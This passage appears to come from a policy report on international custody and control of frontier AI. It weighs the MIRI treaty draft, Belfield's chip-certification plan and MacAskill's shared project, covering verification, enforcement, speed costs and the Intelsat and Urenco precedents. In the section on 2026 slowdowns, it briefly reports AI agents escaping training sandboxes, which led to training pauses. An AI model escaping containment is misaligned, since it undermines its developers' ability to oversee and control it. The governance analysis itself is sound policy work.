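An authorization procedure binds only the developers who apply, so custodians also have to deal with anyone who trains a successor without asking. Their options depend on who that is. If a company inside a member state does it, the government can send in auditors or the police. If a member government does it in secret, it controls the police, so the other members have to detect the training from outside the country and then confront a partner. A state that never joined hasn't broken any agreement, but the members can make training harder for it, pay it to abstain, or threaten it.

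Two published plans, which use much the same instruments, cover in detail how to stop unauthorized training. The draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI would have the United States and China jointly supervise a ban on almost all large training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) would let countries import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation.

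### What each instrument can show

Records of who holds advanced chips show how much training a country could do. Under MIRI's draft, each government would have 120 days to tell a central technical body the location, type and number of chips in every sizeable cluster. Governments would then update this register every 90 days and announce any transfer 14 days ahead. Belfield thinks a registry could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, which designs most AI chips; TSMC, which manufactures most of them; and Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which own many large data centres.

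These records help most when governments compare them. If Nvidia's sales to a country exceed the number of chips its government has declared, the other members know how many chips to ask about. The records are less useful for tracing chips that were transferred before anyone kept track. MIRI estimates that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s, a common Nvidia chip, into China.

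The lower a treaty sets its limit on training compute, the smaller the clusters inspectors must find. MIRI's draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI calculates how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach that limit and sets target dates for registering them. The same clusters would take 1,000 times as long to reach MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Chips in the cluster (H100s or equivalent) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | Target date for registration |
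|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | Year 2 |

To enforce MacAskill's limit, inspectors would only have to watch the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need at least 70 megawatts, and satellites can pick out the power lines and waste heat. MIRI thinks intelligence services can probably locate sites down to about 10,000 chips. To enforce MIRI's own limit, governments would have to find clusters of a hundred chips, and they would depend on sales records, compulsory reporting and informants to do it. If members lowered MacAskill's limit to keep up with better algorithms, they would gradually have to find smaller clusters too, which is harder.

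A satellite image can show that a data centre exists but not what its chips are doing, so inspectors need access to the building to find out. MIRI suggests installing cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and requiring operators to declare each job, some of which inspectors would run again to check the declaration. With the methods of 2025, chips exchange far more data when training a model than when answering users. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections between chips so that a site could serve customers but not train models. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors nuclear facilities continuously, using over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals.

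Inspectors would find it much harder to tell whether a finished model is doing dangerous work, such as designing better training methods. MIRI could treat this as a minor problem in August 2025 because existing models didn't clearly seem able to advance AI research much. A year later, by Anthropic's own rating, Claude led a quarter of the company's research. Inspectors might therefore now have to monitor what models are used for as well as what developers train. MIRI expects monitoring use to be more invasive and perhaps eventually impossible.

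People who work on a secret project know its purpose, which cameras can't record. MIRI's draft would require governments to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, punish retaliation against them, and void contracts that forbid them to speak. The treaties behind nuclear inspection contain no such protections. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, so few people could come forward, but a large secret project would need many of them. Such asylum has precedents in US law. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law offered 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states.

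A shut-off switch can end a training run but gives members no information. MIRI mentions a harsher version than MacAskill's, in which the United States and China could each permanently disable the other's clusters. Belfield describes chips that stop working unless another party keeps renewing a signed certificate, and chips that start a large training run only after every party has approved it. Most of these mechanisms need new hardware. MIRI expects it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that hold up against a capable state, and another year or two to fit them to existing chips. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to stay off.

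### A halt supervised by Washington and Beijing

MIRI's agreement would stop general AI from advancing until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which may take decades. It is not a custody arrangement, but if it worked, a jointly held model would hardly become outdated, because nobody, including the custodians, could train a successor.

The draft sorts training runs by size:

- Below 10²² FLOP, about a week's work for 16 H100s, anyone may train without permission.
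- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must report a run in advance, with all its code and data, and may use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both consent in writing, and the technical body can pause the run if it finds worrying abilities.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train, although the technical body can exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

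The upper limit is a thousandth of MacAskill's and about a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4. MIRI deliberately set it below what some existing models had used, to leave a margin for better training methods. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. That is 0.02 percent of the computation used to train Grok 4, so custodians of a model that size could make small adaptations but no major revision.

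Any cluster of more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models, but operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't determine. Training beyond the limits without authorization would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever purpose the developer claimed. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants wanted the same kind of clear signal for uranium.

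The draft also restricts research, because better methods would otherwise let people train dangerous models on ever smaller clusters. The restrictions cover research on methods that greatly improve general models or reduce the computation they need, on training outside monitored facilities, and on better AI chips. An international office would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research, but work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, track their jobs, and place auditors in some organisations.

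MIRI concedes that banning research is normally a bad idea. Its main precedent for a ban is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. AI research would also be harder to control than nuclear weapons research, which took place mostly in government laboratories, whereas about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. A small research effort is much harder to notice than a large training run. Of all the draft's provisions, the research ban probably has the least chance of working as written, and without it the limits on size would become ineffective within a few years.

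The agreement starts with the United States and China because neither could achieve much alone. MIRI estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Together they could offer other states security and access to computing, or impose sanctions on them.

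### Who can act against the strongest member

In MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China are the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. If American satellites spot an unexplained site in China, the United States can request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. Once the Council approves, China has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and foreign officials may search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But approval takes both countries' votes, so either could block an inspection of its own site. MIRI modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the Convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it. MIRI's draft apparently also requires consensus to find that a member has violated the agreement.

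When one of the two great powers suspects the other, it has to rely on its own intelligence services and on its inspectors at declared sites. The draft allows for less physical access by foreign inspectors to sensitive facilities, such as military ones, which rivals would worry about most.

The draft also lets any member act alone on credible evidence. Except in emergencies, the member must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may then sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. It must publicly explain its aim and stop once the threat has ended, and the other members promise not to treat the attack as aggression. MIRI cites as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025, but Iran could not respond with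 nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to bomb the other's data centres over a suspected training run, so the threat would do little to deter either. It is more believable against smaller states, which the two powers could also cut off from most of the world's chips.

MacAskill's project has a similar weakness. Enforcement needs two thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any measure against itself. Baruch wanted to deny violators a veto for this reason. The other founders could switch off the project's data centres, but not a secret one belonging to the American government.

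The allies' best leverage over Washington is probably the chip industry. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Forethought's note lists withholding these machines as a threat that allies could make. Belfield points out that America's allies in East Asia depend on it for their defence against China, so they are unlikely to carry out such a threat. Withholding supplies would also work slowly, because the United States would keep the chips it already had and could finish the training run that caused the dispute.

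### Chips in return for regulation

Belfield does not propose a ban on frontier training. He would use the supply of chips to make companies and governments accept supervision, through four institutions:

1. National regulators require companies to report training runs above a threshold, which several governments had set at around 10²⁶ FLOP when he wrote. Later they also require a risk assessment, and eventually permission, before a run starts. They audit data centres, and a company that refuses to cooperate cannot collect enough chips for a frontier run.
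2. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, sets common standards, checks whether countries follow them, and helps countries share the benefits of AI.
3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that the agency has found compliant. The model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material in the same way. A country that loses its certificate can earn it back.
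4. A partnership of the United States, allied governments and companies trains frontier models itself. It gets the newest chips first, perhaps exclusively, and passes older ones on.

The national regulators are the strongest part of the plan, because they deal with companies through ordinary law. Belfield suggests that they send randomly chosen chips a cryptographic problem, which a chip busy with an undeclared training run would fail to solve in time. The regulators would learn whether a chip was busy but not what it was computing, so companies would not have to reveal trade secrets.

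The first three institutions would tell custodians about successors but would not give them custody. A company in a certified country could legally train a better model than the one the custodians held, and keep it. Only the allied partnership would bring later models under some form of joint control, by getting the chips that rival developers would need. Private developers would then have to join it or build smaller models, although no rule would ban them from training frontier models. Belfield expects the US government to make the partnership's decisions and only consult its allies, whose main recourse would be to leave. This would give the allies much less control than a key that can be used only if six of nine founders agree.

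The plan relies on the small number of companies that make advanced chips. Belfield counts one to three suppliers at many steps of production, compared with 6 to 59 for each type of sensitive nuclear equipment. The controls would therefore need the active support of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They would affect few ordinary buyers, since fewer than one chip in 400,000 is advanced enough to be covered. Belfield also thinks countries could not get around the controls by stockpiling chips, which go out of date within years or even months.

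As algorithms improve, a country with old chips can more easily reach the level of the model in shared custody each year, even while it falls further behind the frontier. The controls would therefore do more to stop an outsider from overtaking the custodians than to stop it from matching the model they hold. Belfield says the case for his plan would be much weaker if frontier models stopped needing more and more computation.

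He expects three further objections to the controls. They encourage smuggling, research into cheaper training, and chipmaking by excluded countries. They divide the world into countries that may have a technology and countries that may not, which could anger big buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. They may also antagonise China. He replies that the United States has restricted chip exports since October 2022 and will probably continue, so certification would at least give excluded countries a way to regain access. But he also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, partly because of worries about espionage. In that case China, the outsider most able to train a successor, could not easily earn a certificate and would gain nothing from the plan.

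Belfield based the plan partly on a US presidential order that required companies to notify the government of their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

### Terms for countries in good standing

MacAskill's plan rewards non-members "in good standing", which stay below 10²⁷ FLOP, and cuts the others off from AI-related trade. The draft treaty in Forethought's note also requires that they have not attacked members, including by cyberattack. It offers them access to models, part of the profits and the promise about sovereignty, as well as trade in products that AI has developed and a fair share of any resources that AI makes valuable. Members also promise not to use AI to persecute people on their soil. Only members get the right to buy frontier chips.

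Most countries could not train at that scale, so they would give up nothing and would probably accept. A country such as the United Arab Emirates, which has money but depends on imported chips, would have good reason to join.

China is the hard case. The draft sets aside 10 percent of the profits for countries in good standing, with half divided equally and half by population. If every country except the nine founders qualified, China would get about 1 percent of the profits, compared with 52 percent for the United States. It would do better as a member, and MacAskill would encourage it to join. It could then buy chips and voting shares. But even if China bought all 23 percent of the shares on sale, the founders, with 67 percent, could still outvote it on every major decision.

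The project would promise to respect China's sovereignty while intending to have the strongest AI in the world, and nobody could force it to keep that promise. China would have no part of the key and no access to the shut-off switches. Giving China one of the switches would make the promise more credible, although Washington would probably object.

How much the trade exclusion would hurt depends on what counts as "AI-related", which the draft does not define. If the term means chips and access to models, China would lose little, because American export controls already deny it the best chips. If it means everything that companies make with the help of AI, the exclusion could eventually cover much of world trade, which would make it a serious threat but also very expensive for members such as Germany and Japan. Sanctions have failed to stop a determined state before. MIRI cites North Korea,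 which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite them.

MacAskill argues that if governments believed AGI was close, they would accept demands they would reject today, because they would fear losing all power to whoever built it first. He uses this to explain why America's allies might threaten the United States with drastic measures and why they would then join the project. The same fear gives China a reason to keep training. States that cannot compete would probably accept his terms, but a state a few months behind the frontier might do so only if it had concluded that it would lose.

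MIRI offers China much more: an equal vote, inspectors in American data centres, and a halt that also binds the United States. This makes it harder to win support in Washington, and MIRI acknowledges that the agreement would give up America's lead. MacAskill's project preserves that lead, so the United States might join it but China probably would not.

### How far governments are from such an agreement

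MIRI judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt development. Six months later, in its *Summary*, MIRI still did not expect governments to adopt the draft in one step. It suggested that a crisis or near miss, a surge of public support for regulation, or policymakers understanding the dangers better might change governments' minds quickly.

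Until then, MIRI proposes that the two countries begin with measures that require little of them. They would jointly promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, extending a 2024 understanding about AI and the control of nuclear weapons, and each would start tracking its own chips. Next, they would set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. The full draft adds a confidential annual report on the abilities of their most important systems and the location and capacity of their data centres. Only after that would they negotiate limits and jointly test ways to verify them.

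Even without limits, advance notice of large training runs would help custodians, who would learn of a likely successor months before its release, in time to decide whether to train their own. Notice is a more realistic first goal than any limit on such runs because it would not require either country to slow down.

The nuclear precedent suggests that the later steps would be slow. Belfield notes that the IAEA agreed its model rules for inspections in the early 1970s, about thirteen years after its founding. He finds this reassuring because it shows that strict inspection can grow from modest beginnings. Governments may have less time with AI. MIRI warns that with each year of delay, more chips spread to more places, governments have more reason to build secret facilities, and inspectors have to deal with more capable models already in use. It therefore recommends that governments start locating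 chips and data centres now, before they agree on any treaty.

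## What a single shared developer costs in speed and competition

Under a single shared developer, one organisation owned by several states would build the models that a handful of competing companies build now, and it would have to wait for its owners' consent. MacAskill concedes in a note for Forethought that an international project would be more bureaucratic than a purely American one and might fall behind its competitors. It might also innovate less than regulated private companies, charge customers more for worse models, and have trouble recruiting researchers and raising money.

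### How approvals use up a lead

A simple calculation gives a feel for the cost of delay. It is an illustration, and its inputs are round numbers. Suppose a shared developer and a rival outside the arrangement work equally fast, and each generation of model takes either of them g months. The shared developer then spends d months getting approval, and makes no progress on the next generation while it waits. It therefore moves at

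s = g / (g + d)

of its rival's pace. Every month the rival gains 1 − s months of progress on it, so a lead of L months is gone after

L / (1 − s)

months.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Seven months is therefore a reasonable starting lead. If each generation takes six months of work and two of approval, the shared developer moves at three quarters of its rival's pace and loses its lead after 28 months. If approval takes six months, it moves at half the pace and loses its lead after 14. The table gives the months until the rival catches up, assuming six months of work per generation.

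| Lead at the start | Approval takes 2 months | Approval takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 | 6 |
| 7 months | 28 | 14 |
| 12 months | 48 | 24 |

The formula is equivalent to (L/d) × (g + d). Since g + d is the length of one cycle, the rival catches up after L/d cycles. Each approval shortens the lead by d months, however long the preceding work took. Founders with a seven-month lead can stay ahead through three two-month approvals, but only one six-month approval.

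The lead runs out much sooner if AI speeds up AI research. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks has already about doubled within a year. If both developers double their pace, six months of work takes three and the rival can close the same gap in three and a half months, but nine governments probably won't read a safety case any faster. With two-month approvals, the lead would last about nine months instead of 28.

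The calculation's biggest omission is an effective ban on frontier training by anyone else. Under such a ban, nobody gains on the shared developer, and a long approval only delays the benefits of a better model. A ban that only slows outsiders also helps. If chip controls cut the rival to three quarters of its former pace, the shared developer can spend two months on every approval and keep its whole lead.

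The estimate omits other factors that make it too pessimistic or too optimistic. The shared developer's researchers could keep running small experiments during a review, and the review might prevent a much longer stoppage later. But followers make progress more easily than leaders do, and a rival that stole the weights would catch up immediately.

### What a larger run buys

MacAskill's main reply to the objection that the project would be slow is that training runs three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt would give it a bigger lead, which it could use to be more cautious.

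The size of that lead depends on how fast rivals advance. If frontier training runs keep growing about fivefold a year, rivals would need about 8 months to reach a run three times the size of today's largest, and about 17 months to reach one ten times the size. Improvements in algorithmic efficiency would shorten those times. If efficiency improves threefold a year while training runs keep growing at that rate, rivals would make up a factor of 3 in about 5 months and a factor of 10 in about 10 months. If it improves sixfold a year, they would need about 4 months and 8 months.

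So a training run ten times larger would make up for the delay of four or five two-month approvals, and one three times larger would make up for two. This would work only once, so to keep the advantage the project would have to outspend its rivals by the same factor in every generation. It would also need proportionally more chips, because a run ten times larger takes ten times as long on the same cluster.

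Chips may matter more than money, since any chip that goes to the project is one a rival doesn't get. MacAskill expects the project to be first in line for new ones. He would have its members press ASML and TSMC to expand production and perhaps even to sell sufficiently advanced chips only to the project. This would speed up the project and slow its rival, so the delay from each approval would matter less.

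### What slowing down cost in 2026

AI companies held back their own work several times in 2026, and their accounts are the nearest thing to evidence of how much speed and competition would be lost with a single shared developer. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, for two weeks on models meant for deployment. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

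In September an agent escaped a training sandbox again, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. Constantin reports that the company later wrote that it had done so "at a real competitive cost". It published no estimate, though its president, Greg Brockman, said in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint so that the engineers could help secure its systems.

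The damage from the pause is hard to see from outside. GPT-6.2 Astra still came out only eleven weeks after its predecessor, though Claude Fable 5.2 had taken first place on Epoch AI's index eight days earlier. Without the pause, OpenAI might have kept first place, or the two models might have come out in the same order anyway.

Anthropic has given a more specific estimate. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei in October defended the company's decision to hold back Mythos, its most capable model at the time, for four months. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, quotes him as writing that the hold, from February to June, probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This matches the arithmetic above, where a lead of several months covers one four-month wait and little more. But the estimate is the company's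 own, and a company defending its safety record benefits from a high one.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes his main reasons, which were to better protect the weights and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei called six weeks substantial. It is between an eighth and a quarter of a 6 to 12 month lead over China, and it could be half the gap between American rivals, who are rarely more than a few months apart.

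The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems during the delay. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than a hundred others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Small-scale research continued throughout, so the delay probably set progress back by less than six weeks.

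Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Meanwhile, the company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Its share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its indexes, so the rise is weak evidence about the delay.

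The blog does accept that Anthropic delayed training, because the company had already disclosed the delay to investors in October, in a prospectus where false statements carry legal risk. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the prospectus also lists slower progress against competitors and effects on revenue as risks. The prospectus is better evidence of a real setback than either company's blog posts, though lawyers tend to include even unlikely risks in such documents.

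A shared developer would do better on verification, because its owners would have approved the start date themselves and inspectors would know whether the chips were running. In a post summarised by NDTV Profit, OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals hold to comparable standards. A shared developer would avoid this problem. With no rivals inside the member states, it would lose only its lead over outsiders by pausing.

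Licensing could achieve much of this without a monopoly. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one wouldn't put any American company behind another if the law bound them all. They would still lose up to three months per generation to a Chinese company that didn't wait. Amodei wants the law anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects only a full stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

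### Fewer attempts and weaker pressure

With one developer, the world also gets fewer independent attempts at each problem. If five companies each had an independent 20 percent chance of finding a major new training method in a given year, the chance that at least one would find it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. A single developer with the same odds would have a 20 percent chance. The same arithmetic favoured a monopoly earlier, when the event was a disaster rather than a discovery.

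The project could recover part of the difference by hiring several contractors or running several teams in parallel, as in the version of MAGIC with up to ten laboratories. But the teams would share a budget and a board, and a board that is sure of one method tends to fund it in every team. Scarcity can also push developers towards ideas that a rich monopolist has no need to look for. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came close to frontier performance while spending less, through new model designs and a narrower focus.

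People who think AI is moving too fast will see some of this as a benefit. With fewer discoveries about training, compute thresholds would also stay effective for longer. The loss is harder to defend for methods that make models safer or easier to monitor, where five attempts are better than one even for people who want AI to slow down.

Amodei makes a related argument for competition. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he tells them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations the other companies nearly always become interested in the practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". He admits that it works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. His evidence is his own hiring experience. Still, the mechanism needs at least two employers, because in a monopoly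 a researcher who objected to the developer's methods would have nowhere else to do frontier work.

OpenAI also says it prefers a competitive ecosystem to a race with a single winner. In Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, lists one laboratory gaining too much power among the ways AI could go badly. A shared monopoly would eliminate or absorb both men's companies, so neither is neutral. Altman's warning also applies more to a private winner than to a project whose owners can outvote or block one another.

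The most ordinary cost of a single shared developer is higher prices. OpenAI faced competition when it priced GPT-6.2 Sol far below the equally good GPT-6 Astra. The governments founding MacAskill's project would set the price of access and share the profits, so they would gain from a high price. A charter could tie prices to costs, as regulators do for electricity networks, but regulators find this difficult even for products that barely change. It would be harder for a product that changes every few months.

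Developers below the frontier would put some limit on the project's prices. As long as the ban leaves them room to train, they will match each of the project's models after a while, as open-weight models now match frontier models after four to eight months. The project could then charge a premium only for its most recent progress. The members would lose this protection if they lowered the compute threshold far enough to keep these developers well behind.

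### Hiring researchers and raising money

Many of the best AI researchers would hesitate to join a government laboratory, and the security rules would make the job unpleasant. MacAskill thinks an international project would find recruiting easier than a purely American one. Researchers from other countries might not want to help the United States dominate everyone else, and their governments could threaten to forbid it. Even Americans might accept tight security more readily for a project with a broader purpose.

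This is plausible, but the relevant competition is with private companies, which offer shares. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 was the largest on record and raised $81 billion. A treaty organisation could pay high salaries, but it would need an unusual structure to give its staff a similar stake. If the monopoly were complete, researchers could not move to another company, though they could still leave the field or move to a country outside the agreement.

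Private companies have also become very good at raising capital. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the listing, still had $131 billion of it, and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing. A shared developer would have to match commitments like these to replace even one of the companies it displaced.

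If the founders in MacAskill's plan had to fund $800 billion in proportion to their shares, the United States would owe $416 billion and the other eight founders would owe $120 billion between them. An equal split among those eight would be $15 billion each, roughly 6 percent of New Zealand's annual output. Outside buyers would have to provide $184 billion. The remaining $80 billion is for the 10 percent of shares that the plan reserves for countries in good standing, and the draft doesn't specify who would pay for those.

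Governments' ability to guarantee chip orders and remove obstacles to building power plants may matter more than cash when suppliers are the bottleneck. MacAskill thinks cost-sharing would appeal most to US leaders if they expected AI to be about as important as electricity. If they expected an explosive acceleration, they would care more about control and pay far more to get it.

### A consortium that leaves its rivals alone

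In a memo hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis and 28 colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, argue that countries other than the United States and China could build frontier models together. These "bridge powers" would pool their computing, researchers and data in a partnership like Airbus. They would not ask anyone else to stop training, so their citizens would keep the choice and lower prices that competition brings.

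The G7 countries other than the United States start far behind it in AI computing. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing at about 75 percent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. They count the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips in the United States in October 2025 and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined, about 7 percent as many. But they point out that a country needs computing for users in proportion to its population, while training a model costs the same however many people use it. Ten countries that train one model together therefore pay for one training run instead of ten.

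One forecast puts the hardware cost of the leading training run at $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the leading cluster at $20.6 billion in 2028. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, and has committed over €20 billion to its AI facilities. By MIRI's figures, 100,000 H100s take about four months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the computation used to train Grok 4. But if the frontier keeps growing fivefold a year, a leading run in mid-2027 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP. With 100,000 H100s each, the five sites together would need ten months for that. Newer chips would shorten the run, but the distance between the sites would slow it.

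The cost projections also look low beside other estimates. If the blueprint's trend continued, the leading run would cost about $37 billion in 2030, whereas MacAskill expects a trillion. The estimates may cover different things, but a group of rich countries could afford MacAskill's tenfold advantage at $37 billion a run, while nobody could at a trillion. Abecassis and colleagues write that the partnership would probably need significantly more investment beyond the planned facilities to keep up, and that no single bridge power could sustain the continuous research on its own.

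They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one now. They think good salaries and an inspiring project could "call home" a large share of them. They also say that Meta seems to have struggled to reach the frontier, despite its chips and data, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. But the 87 include anyone on the list who grew up in Paris or Toronto and now works in California, and the figure doesn't show how many would move back. Citations also reward work done over decades, which may not be the skill that a frontier laboratory needs most.

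The partnership would try to compete in a narrower field. Members could share one expensive pre-training run and then specialise, split the cost of expert data labelling, and sell to industries such as defence that need reliable models under their own control. This seems more realistic than matching American spending. It would give the members a model that no supplier could switch off, a goal that never required a monopoly.

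However, a partnership like this starts behind its rivals, so it has no lead to offset the slow approvals of a custody scheme. With the figures used above, six months of work and two of approval, it would fall another three months behind each year. To hold its position, it would have to approve its successors very quickly or find better methods than its rivals.

### Intelsat and the end of its protection

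Intelsat, the satellite organisation MacAskill named his project after, came closer to a shared monopoly than most international ventures. Its history spans several generations of a costly technology, and Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) covers it in detail. In 1962 the US Congress created COMSAT, a private company under partial government influence, to build a global satellite system with other countries. In 1964 the United States, several European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements to own that system together.

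The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and the agreements guaranteed that its share could never fall below 50.5. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 points from other members, which meant some European support. For decisions about budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5, so the Europeans could delay a launch by two months but not block it permanently. An AI project could copy this rule for approving training runs. This would cap d in the calculation above, but it would weaken the veto that protects the smaller founders.

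COMSAT managed the Intelsat system for its first 15 years and bought the satellites from outside companies through competitive contracts. Members' firms received work in proportion to their investment only if their price and quality were competitive. Hughes Aircraft built the first, second and fourth generations of satellite, TRW the third and Ford Aerospace the fifth. Intelsat had one owner and one network but kept several companies bidding for the work. COMSAT also raised money easily. Its share sale brought in $200 million, about $2 billion today, and investors wanted more shares than it offered.

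The organisation launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the globe by 1969, in time for the moon landing. For more than a decade it had a near-monopoly on international satellite communication. The interim agreements forbade members to set up regional systems, and the Soviet rival, Intersputnik, stayed tiny.

That protection did not last. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself, and created a procedure for members to set up separate systems. Domestic satellite systems began competing in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. In the 1990s fibre-optic cables took over most telephone traffic between fixed points. Intelsat had to cut its prices in rich countries, and its rules required it to charge all customers the same rates, so poor countries got the lower prices too. Member governments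 privatised it in 2001. The price cuts suggest that customers had been paying more because of the monopoly, although the early network might not have reached developing countries without it.

Forethought acknowledges that AGI has greater benefits and more important military uses than communication satellites did, and that governments played a larger part in developing satellites, but argues that the comparison still holds. The size of the technological lead is a more important difference. In 1964 the European governments considered building a rival satellite system but concluded that they lacked the technology. China is only months behind in AI, and its companies already sell models that compete with American ones. A second satellite network also did no harm to the first, whereas a rival's stronger AI could attack the shared developer's members.

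Intelsat's rules protected it against other satellites, but it lost much of its business to cables, which the rules didn't cover. This is the part of its history most likely to repeat itself, because an AI monopoly defined by the size of training runs faces the same danger from any method that doesn't need a large run.

### Urenco, a shared technology with competitors

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had each been developing gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactors and can also enrich it for bombs. In March 1970 they signed the Treaty of Almelo, agreeing to pool the work. The resulting company, Urenco, has run plants in all three countries. A joint committee of the governments supervises it, and each government has a veto. Dutch objections to a contract with Brazil strained the partnership for several years in the 1970s, so joint control did cause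 delays.

Urenco never had a monopoly. At the start, the United States supplied nearly all the West's enriched uranium through gaseous diffusion, an older method that uses around 50 times as much electricity as Urenco's centrifuges. France led a rival diffusion consortium, Eurodif, from 1973, and the Soviet Union also sold enrichment to Western power companies. Urenco began small, improved its centrifuges over several generations, and won customers with lower prices. The last French diffusion plant closed in 2012 and the last American one in 2013. France replaced its plant with centrifuges from a company that Urenco and its French competitor have jointly owned since 2006.

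This case is encouraging for shared custody. Three governments kept joint control of a dangerous technology for half a century, through many improvements, and their vetoes did not stop Urenco from overtaking larger competitors. Customers had other suppliers throughout. Under Urenco's arrangement with the French, one company holds the secret centrifuge design and two compete to sell what the machines produce. Custodians of an AI model could similarly let several companies sell access to it.

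Centrifuges can run for decades, though, so a government that took a year to approve something seldom lost the market as a result. Enriched uranium is also a standard product, so a power station gets the same electricity from a supplier with older machines. A competitor with better machines threatened Urenco's profits but not anyone's security. The governments did not have to decide every few months whether the next centrifuge was too capable to build.

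Urenco's secrets also leaked. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which later used the technology to make material for nuclear weapons. Pakistan needed years, and parts from many foreign suppliers, to turn the designs into working machines. Someone who copied a model's weights would only need enough chips to run them.

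## Revising the rules, withdrawing, and dividing what is held

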